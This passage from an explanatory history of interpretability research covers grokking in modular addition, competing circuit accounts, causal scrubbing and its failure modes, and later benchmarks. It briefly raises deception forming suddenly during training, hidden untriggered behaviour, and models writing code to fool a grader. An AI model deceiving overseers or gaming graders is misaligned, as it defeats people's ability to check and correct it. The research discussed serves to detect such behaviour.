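Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually during training and underlie an apparently sudden change in behaviour. Both start by writing the logits as a combination of waves in $a$ and $b$:

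- Restricted loss is the loss when only the constant term and the waves for $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ at the key frequencies remain. It measures how well the network would do with the general algorithm alone. The August post called it "trig loss".
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing the key frequencies and keeping everything else. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so they should survive this, and the general algorithm should not.

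Using these measures, Nanda and colleagues divided training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high | rises | begins to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

During the middle phase, the ordinary losses barely change for 8,000 epochs, but the network gets more and more of its training performance from the general algorithm. It still fails on unseen pairs because the memorised part adds large errors to its answers. As weight decay then removes the memorised part, performance on unseen pairs suddenly improves. The general algorithm is already in place by then, which rules out the idea that the network moves at random among solutions that fit the training data until it finds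 one that generalises.

According to the researchers, the network switches from memorising to the general algorithm because memorising more pairs takes more weight, while the general algorithm needs the same amount however many pairs there are. With enough data, the general algorithm reaches the same loss with less weight, but it is harder to learn because its parts are useful only in combination. The experiments with different amounts of data fit this explanation. Networks that saw 30 to 50 per cent of the pairs grokked. Those that saw 60 per cent or more generalised straight away, and those that saw 10 or 20 per cent never generalised within 40,000 epochs. Networks also failed to grok without weight decay or some other regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions). *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) built on the same division and treated memorising and generalising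 circuits as the only two families that matter for the loss on this task.

In a comment on the August post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked why training would strengthen a general circuit that was still too weak to replace memorisation, given that weight decay penalises any extra weight. Nanda replied that the network was probably shrinking the memorised part at the same time, but that he had not looked closely enough to be confident.

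The measures could have predicted the jump only in a limited sense. Somebody who already knew the algorithm could have watched excluded loss rise and concluded that a general solution was forming. The measures also rely on the key frequencies of the finished network, although the researchers mention a version that tries all 56 possible frequencies and doesn't need the finished network. Neither measure indicated when the jump would come, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict this. The restricted loss curve is also not perfectly smooth, since it bends where grokking begins.

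Nanda and Lieberum speculated that many circuits in large models form suddenly, and that a dangerous capability such as deception might too. If so, regular testing during training could give little warning. They wanted progress measures to give earlier warning, but for modular addition the researchers could define one only after taking apart a finished network. For a capability that no model has yet, they would have to learn the mechanism from something smaller or simpler.

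In a later review of the 2022 post, Nanda called it one of the coolest pieces of research he had done, but overrated. He thought its main value was in proving that a network could be reverse engineered at all. Grokking is fragile, since slightly more or less data makes it disappear, and it is not a good model of how large language models learn, because they rarely see the same text often enough. He also warned that even a one-layer language model is much harder to interpret.

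### Do other networks do the same?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tried to generalise the result in February 2023. Addition modulo 113 is an example of what mathematicians call a group, a set of elements with a well-behaved rule for combining any two. The ways of reordering five objects form another, with 120 elements. Mathematicians can represent the elements of a group $g$ as matrices $\rho(g)$, chosen so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. The proposed algorithm looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each candidate $c$ by

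$$\text{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right),$$

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$. The score is highest when $c = ab$. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

On reorderings of five objects, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits, and training went through the same three phases. Chughtai and colleagues then examined seven groups and two architectures. They concluded that networks always use this family of algorithms, but that a network's random starting point partly determines which representations it learns and how many. Studying one network would therefore not be enough to know the details of another.

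Later in 2023, Stander, Yu and colleagues contradicted the first conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They trained the same architecture on reorderings of five and six objects and found a different mechanism. Almost every neuron sorted the inputs into a few classes, called cosets, such as all the reorderings that put object 5 first. The network can identify the answer by combining enough of these yes-or-no facts, without any neuron multiplying matrices. The activations of these neurons still fall largely within the subspace that Chughtai and colleagues had found, so their fits and ablations could succeed even if their account of the mechanism was wrong. Stander and colleagues wrote that even in this setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

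Researchers also found an alternative algorithm for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention weights were all fixed at the same value, so that attention could not multiply anything. They called the original algorithm the Clock and attributed a different one, the Pizza, to the second network.

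The Pizza starts from the same circles but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. In the earlier example, 50 and 80 are at 70.1° and −31.9°, so their midpoint lies in the direction 19.1°, exactly half the angle of the right answer. In general the midpoint is

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

Finding it takes only addition. The network must then double the angle, and for this it can use absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The score for $c$ becomes

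$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

The extra factor is a weakness because when $a$ and $b$ are almost opposite each other on a circle, their midpoint is near the centre and the score is close to zero for every answer. Using several circles can compensate for this. The second network's accuracy was 91.4 per cent with three circles and 32.8 per cent when the researchers cut it down to one.

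The extra factor also makes the two algorithms distinguishable, because the score of the right answer should depend on the distance between $a$ and $b$ only in the Pizza algorithm. When one circle was isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. As Zhong and colleagues strengthened the attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, with wider networks switching at higher attention strengths. Only about a third of their successful one-layer transformers had clearly circular number representations. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, which is a fair description of the usual set-ups but not of every network that solves the task.

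### One algorithm after all?

Two papers from 2025 argued that these differences are smaller than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, compared the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, in which several remainders together identify a number. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors like these, but each frequency still narrows the possibilities approximately. On the circle for frequency 14, 17 is too close to its neighbours 9 and 25 to be told apart from them, but the other frequencies rule them out.

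This explains why a handful of frequencies is enough. McCracken and colleagues proved that, under their model of the neurons, a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to separate right answers from wrong ones by a comfortable margin. They found the same growth in trained networks over a wide range of moduli, except in networks with one hidden layer and no learned number vectors. Those networks use every available frequency, and the researchers could not explain why. They deliberately kept their algorithm abstract, describing it as a template that the Clock and the Pizza carry out in different ways, so it does not determine which of the two a given network uses.

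Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues took up that question in *On the geometry and topology of representations* in December 2025. They downloaded the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency together. In the supposed Clock network, these inputs formed the same flat disc as in the Pizza network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variance. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

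If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the January 2023 paper was correct about the circles, the few frequencies and the peak at the right answer, but partly wrong about the multiplication. The ReLUs would do nearly all of the multiplying, and attention would contribute little. The comparison is not quite direct, because Nanda and colleagues fitted formulas to the neurons' outputs, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the neurons' inputs, in networks that add modulo 59. Reaching this point took several teams almost three years, although the network had only one layer and the mathematics of the task was already well understood.

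### Circles in a language model

In the August 2022 post, Nanda suggested looking for similar algorithms in language models that had learned to add. By 2026 several groups had found circular representations of numbers in such models. In *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the interpretability company Goodfire studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The researchers found a group of neurons in layer 18 that adds numbers by working on several circles in parallel. The circles have periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, on which the model represents 17 as 1, 2, 7 and 17 respectively.

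The same neurons help with questions about days and months. When asked for the month six months after August, Llama turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than going round a circle of twelve months. When the researchers changed the sum on all the circles at once, the model answered with a different month, so the circles do affect its answer. But they had to make the circles many times larger than normal to get this effect, and Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete".

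Llama and the small transformer both turn addition into separate problems on circles and combine the results, but Llama's periods fit decimal notation, while the small network's frequencies varied with its random starting weights. The earlier work was useful mainly because researchers learned from it what to look for. Goodfire says it would not have found the mechanism without knowing from previous studies that language models represent numbers this way.

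## Causal scrubbing and the dispute over how to test explanations

The dispute over modular addition lasted as long as it did partly because the field had no agreed way to test an explanation. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from December 2022, was an attempt to supply one. Until then, researchers had mostly chosen their own checks. The Anthropic team that studied induction heads gave six separate lines of evidence. The researchers who found the indirect-object circuit replaced everything outside it with averages, and Nanda and Lieberum deleted the key frequencies from their modular addition network. These checks were sensible, but a reader had to understand both the network and the explanation in depth to judge whether they were enough. Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Buck Shlegeris and five colleagues at Redwood wanted a procedure that would derive the test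 mechanically from the explanation.

### From an explanation to a test

The researcher starts by writing the network as a graph, $G$, in which each node is a calculation and each arrow passes a result from one node to another. The researcher can divide the network into nodes in any way, as long as the graph gives the same output as the network on every input in the dataset. Usually the last node computes the loss.

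The explanation is a second graph, $I$, whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3. A mapping pairs each node of $I$ with a different node of $G$ and preserves the arrows between nodes. Under the hypothesis, any unpaired part of $G$ is irrelevant.

Such a hypothesis implies that many activations are interchangeable. If a node represents only whether a number is greater than 3, its activation for 8 should work as well as its activation for 5. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis permits, all in one run. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each node it draws a random input on which the matching node of $I$ has the same value, then repeats the procedure from there with the new input.

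Redwood's example is a network that takes three numbers and outputs whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that node A checks the first number, node B checks the second, node D combines the two results, and node C is irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), the right answer is "true".

1. D should depend only on the answer, so the algorithm draws another input with the answer "true", say (8, 0, 4).
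2. On that input the first number is greater than 3. The algorithm draws another input of which this is true, say (4, 9, 1), and gives A the 4. A's other two numbers come from a random input, since they should make no difference.
3. The second number, 0, is not greater than 3. The algorithm draws another such input, say (6, 2, 5), and gives B the 2, again with random numbers in the other places.
4. C runs on a completely random input.
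5. The network combines these activations, and the researcher compares its answer with the right one for (5, 6, 7).

If the hypothesis is correct, the network still answers "true". But if A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 4, replacing the 5 with a 4 makes A's check fail. B's check also fails, as it should, so the network wrongly answers "false". Running the network only on (5, 6, 7) would not have exposed the mistake in the hypothesis.

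The replacements come from real inputs so that each component still produces the sort of values it normally does. Setting a component to zero could instead activate a backup, which would make the component look useless.

After many such runs, the researcher compares the average loss of the scrubbed network with that of the original:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

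Here $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss after shuffling the network's answers among the inputs. If the random loss is 1.2, the scrubbed loss 0.4 and the original loss 0.2, the hypothesis recovers 0.8 of the 1.0 difference between the random and original losses, or 80 per cent. The score can be negative or exceed 100 per cent.

### Balancing brackets

Redwood first tried the method on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The team had already studied this network by hand. A string is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones when counted from the right. The researchers believed that two attention heads output the result of the first check and a third head output the result of the second. All three used the output of a head in the first layer that measured the proportion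 of opening brackets from each position to the end.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the totals, and a third checks the order | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 93% |
| As above, with details of how those two heads get their information | 88% |
| Instead, with details of how the third head checks each position | 77% |
| The same, with a better description of the first-layer head | 84% |
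| Both sets of details together | 72% |

The score generally falls as a hypothesis becomes more detailed, because more detail allows more replacements. The last hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 different strings. Redwood Research concluded that the account was reasonable but subtly wrong in several places.

The percentages also look better than they are. The original loss was 0.0003 and the random loss was 4.30, which is so high because the network is very confident, so each wrong answer adds a lot to the loss. Only 26 per cent of the strings were balanced. Always putting the chance of balance at 26 per cent, without looking at the string, would give a loss of about 0.57, equivalent to a score of 87 per cent. The final hypothesis did worse, with a loss of 1.22. A member of the team conceded in the comments that the post should have included this comparison, but argued that the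 result still meant something for such a confident network. A critic replied that nobody else should be expected to care about numbers worse than a constant guess without a very thorough justification.

### Induction heads under scrubbing

The other test case was the induction heads of a small language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the standard account, these heads rely on a previous-token head. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested three parts of this account separately. The claim about what the induction heads copy recovered 90 per cent of the loss, the claim about their keys 79 per cent, and the claim about their queries 51 per cent. Tested together, the three claims recovered only 35 per cent.

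They then relaxed the hypothesis in stages.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Keys and queries use the last three tokens | 76% |
| The previous-token head and three others operate without any scrubbing | 91% |
| Those three heads behave as if they always attended to the current token | 86% |

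The researchers preferred the last version to the one that scored 91 per cent because it is more specific about what the first layer does. The improvement from using three tokens fits the idea that induction heads match short phrases, so two matching tokens in a row count for more than a single match.

These scores are not comparable with those for brackets. Here, a score of zero corresponds to giving a different text to only the induction heads, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to help. On that scale, the textbook circuit explains about a third of what the induction heads contribute. The Redwood team had asked some of the original induction-head researchers to guess the score beforehand, and their guesses were roughly right.

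### How a false explanation can pass

Nanda welcomed the method in the comments on Redwood Research's main post but worried that it set too strict a standard for calling something a circuit. He also wondered how often well-meaning people would get false positives, and his problem list invited readers to look for cases where the method fails. He hoped it could find circuits as well as verify them. A Redwood researcher replied that they had found circuits fairly easily by resampling one component at a time, keeping those that mattered, and then searching among the components that fed into them. Conmy's automatic circuit-finding program drew on causal scrubbing in much this way.

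The Redwood team had itself listed several weaknesses in the method. It allows a swap only when two inputs have exactly the same value in the explanation, so it cannot exchange nearly equal values of a continuous feature. It also needs suitable inputs in the dataset, and a hypothesis about a particular name at three particular positions may fit only one text. If two features always occur together in the data, the method cannot show which of them a component detects.

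More seriously, an incomplete explanation can score too well. For example, if a hypothesis leaves out the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit, scrubbing may remove some of the harm they do, which can offset losses elsewhere and hide that other components are missing. Resampling can also destroy correlations that were hurting the network's performance. In one bracket experiment, adding detail to a hypothesis raised its score from 77 to 84 per cent, and the researchers thought the increase was unjustified. They proposed letting an adversary make a hypothesis more specific in whatever way changed the result most, so that an explanation would pass only if it included everything that mattered.

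In March 2023, Scheurer and colleagues tested the method on artificial programs whose workings they knew (*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*). It did well on a program that added four digits in a fixed order. They tried all 24 possible orders as hypotheses, and the more of the order a hypothesis got wrong, the higher the scrubbed loss.

They then built a program that added up a list whose last entry was either −1 or +1, then added 2, so its answer was always wrong by 2. The false hypothesis was that the program ignored the last entry, so scrubbing replaced that entry at random. In a quarter of cases −1 replaced +1 and the error fell to 0. In another quarter +1 replaced −1 and the error rose to 4, and in the remaining half the error stayed at 2. The average error was still 2, so the false hypothesis recovered 100 per cent of the loss.

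This kind of cancellation can happen only when the original network makes errors that scrubbing can accidentally correct. It also depends on the error measure. With squared errors, the average in this example would have risen from 4 to 6 and exposed the problem. Scheurer and colleagues recommended looking at the loss on individual inputs, which Redwood had also begun to do.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* also objected that causal scrubbing cannot distinguish two programs that always give the same output, such as two different sorting algorithms. A reply pointed out that this is true only if the hypothesis treats the sorting as a single step. If the hypothesis divides quicksort into several nodes and the network really uses mergesort, the scrubbed network will fail. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how detailed the hypothesis was.

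For example, one researcher reported that the modular addition network's algorithm held up quite well when he checked it with his own version of causal scrubbing. However, a hypothesis in which one node computes $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ would pass whether the attention heads or the ReLUs did the multiplying, and later studies disputed which of them did.

### The comparison with causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford had been working on a closely related method since 2020. It comes from the theory of causal abstraction, which is about when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more complicated one. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes how researchers used an early version of the method to explain why transformers could handle new combinations of negation and word meaning. A reader on the forum complained that AI safety researchers seemed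 not to have engaged with this work.

In this approach the researcher intervenes on the network and the explanation in matching ways and checks that their outputs still agree. In the example with three numbers, suppose the input is (5, 0, 7) and the researcher replaces A's activation with one from an input that starts with 2. The explanation's answer changes to "false", so the network's answer should change too. Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because it allows only replacements that leave every value in the explanation unchanged.

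In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) compared the two methods with a third, locally consistent abstractions, which Jenner had proposed. The third method checks each step of the computation separately instead of following an intervention through to the output. They found that each method accepts some explanations that another rejects.

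- Causal scrubbing accepts an "explanation" in which every node simply stores everything it receives. This explains nothing, but it permits no replacements, so the score is perfect. The other two methods reject it.
- Causal scrubbing can also be the strictest of the three. It gives every path through the network its own copy of the input, so it can mix more inputs in one run than the other methods can. The cost is that computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.
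- If a network contains two copies of a circuit and averages their results, the step-by-step method will often accept an explanation that mentions only one copy. The other two reject it.
- The step-by-step method does reject invented mechanisms that have no effect on the output, whereas causal scrubbing and the Stanford method can let them through.

A related objection on the forum was that causal scrubbing would accept the claim that the entire model is relevant to every behaviour. Redwood had experimented with penalising larger explanations to prevent this. Jenner and colleagues were not sure that the strictest possible test would be best, because a stricter test makes acceptable explanations harder to find and may require them to include more of the network. An explanation that already covers an abnormal mechanism does not help researchers notice when the network starts to behave abnormally.

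Geiger and colleagues (2025) later extended the theory of causal abstraction to cover causal scrubbing, activation patching, sparse autoencoders, steering and several other methods. They also formally defined graded faithfulness, for explanations that are only partly right. Describing the methods in the same terms makes it easier to state exactly how two tests differ, but someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable for a given purpose.

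### Casper's engineering standard

Stephen Casper, a PhD student at MIT, posted *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* on the forum in February 2023. He argued that researchers relied too much on intuition and hand-picked demonstrations. In his view, a good interpretability tool should help an engineer do something useful, and do it at least as well as the alternatives. For example, it might help the engineer predict how a network will handle unfamiliar inputs, change the network's behaviour, or replace the network with a simpler program.

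He also challenged researchers to work out the hidden rules that two small networks had learned. Marius Hobbhahn and Stefan Heimersheim found both rules and used tests in the style of causal scrubbing to confirm their answers. So the two standards can be used together, at least on small networks where a right answer exists.

The case against Casper's standard was Nanda's argument that basic science has to come first. Another difficulty with the standard is that a tool can be useful even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Subtracting a vector may change a model's behaviour without showing how the model produced it. This hardly matters for ordinary debugging, but it matters to someone who wants to rule out hidden behaviour that no test has triggered. On the other hand, causal scrubbing had shown that even careful explanations of tiny networks were incomplete, so it was fair to ask when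 the basic science would be good enough to use.

### Redwood gives up on the method

Redwood's own researchers moved towards Casper's position. Within a few months of the first post, one of them wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew what the scores meant, because he couldn't tell whether a low score meant that an explanation was basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. He wanted to keep using the score to search for explanations, but to judge them by whether they helped with practical tasks, such as constructing inputs that fool the network.

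In a later review of Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris wrote that its main contribution had been negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability "a few months later". He was glad they did. He still thought the score was by far the most reasonable measure available, but he no longer believed that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of realistic models, so he no longer saw a point in measuring faithfulness. Alexandre Variengien, who helped discover the indirect-object circuit, tested it at Redwood and got results that Shlegeris called "mediocre".

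Shlegeris gave three reasons why few others had taken up the method: it was tedious to implement, it made researchers' explanations look bad, and researchers in the field were not very interested in checking whether their explanations were faithful. Another commenter replied that people had used it on many toy models with decent success.

In December 2023, Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt debated the wider question with Nanda in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). The Redwood side urged Nanda to choose either work that is useful immediately, and therefore easy to evaluate, or work that directly tests the field's most ambitious hopes. They advised against extending middling results to bigger models. Two years later, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved most of the way to the first option when it pivoted to proxy tasks.

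### Later benchmarks

Aaron Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods on the same problems. It covers four tasks and five language models. One part ranks methods for finding circuits and scores them at a range of circuit sizes, so a method gains little by including the whole network. The other part ranks methods for locating a particular variable in a model's activations. A supervised method from the causal abstraction work did best on this second part, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

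*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, to which Casper also contributed, treats the validation of methods as unfinished business.

An Anthropic study, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., August 2026), comes closer to Casper's standard. It examines whether interpretability tools help anyone predict what a model will do. Its system, CHIVE, searches a model's responses for unexpected behaviour and has an AI agent investigate the cause. The agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, reruns the model, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a Gemma model made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameter names were misleading, so renaming them should prevent the error.

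The researchers then gave a second agent the original transcript and one proposed edit, and asked it how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some of these agents could also make five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, and an activation oracle, which answers questions about them. All three had helped in earlier tests on models that researchers had deliberately altered, but here none improved on predictions made from the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predicting model, and better prompting for tool use did not change it.

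The tools sometimes helped. For the coding error, the natural-language autoencoder's output described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which pointed to the misleading names. In other cases, the tools' output missed the relevant information or misled the agent. It usually described the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, both of which the agent could already see in the transcript, but almost never showed whether one caused the other.

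Causal scrubbing and CHIVE both test an explanation by intervening and observing the result, but CHIVE changes the prompt instead of the activations, so it works on large models and needs no graph of the network. Unlike the bracket experiment, it also includes a comparison with a predictor that uses no interpretability. The result is strong evidence about these three tools on this task, but weaker evidence about circuit analysis, which the researchers did not test, and about more elaborate behaviour such as writing code to fool a grader, since most of the cases were simple mistakes or odd choices.

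Anthropic uses such tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models, often to support statements about what a model believed when it acted. Karvonen and colleagues defend this use because the tools provide evidence about internal states that no other method can provide. But they advise treating any causal claim that rests on a tool's output as suggestive, and checking it where possible by changing the prompt or the activations and rerunning the model.
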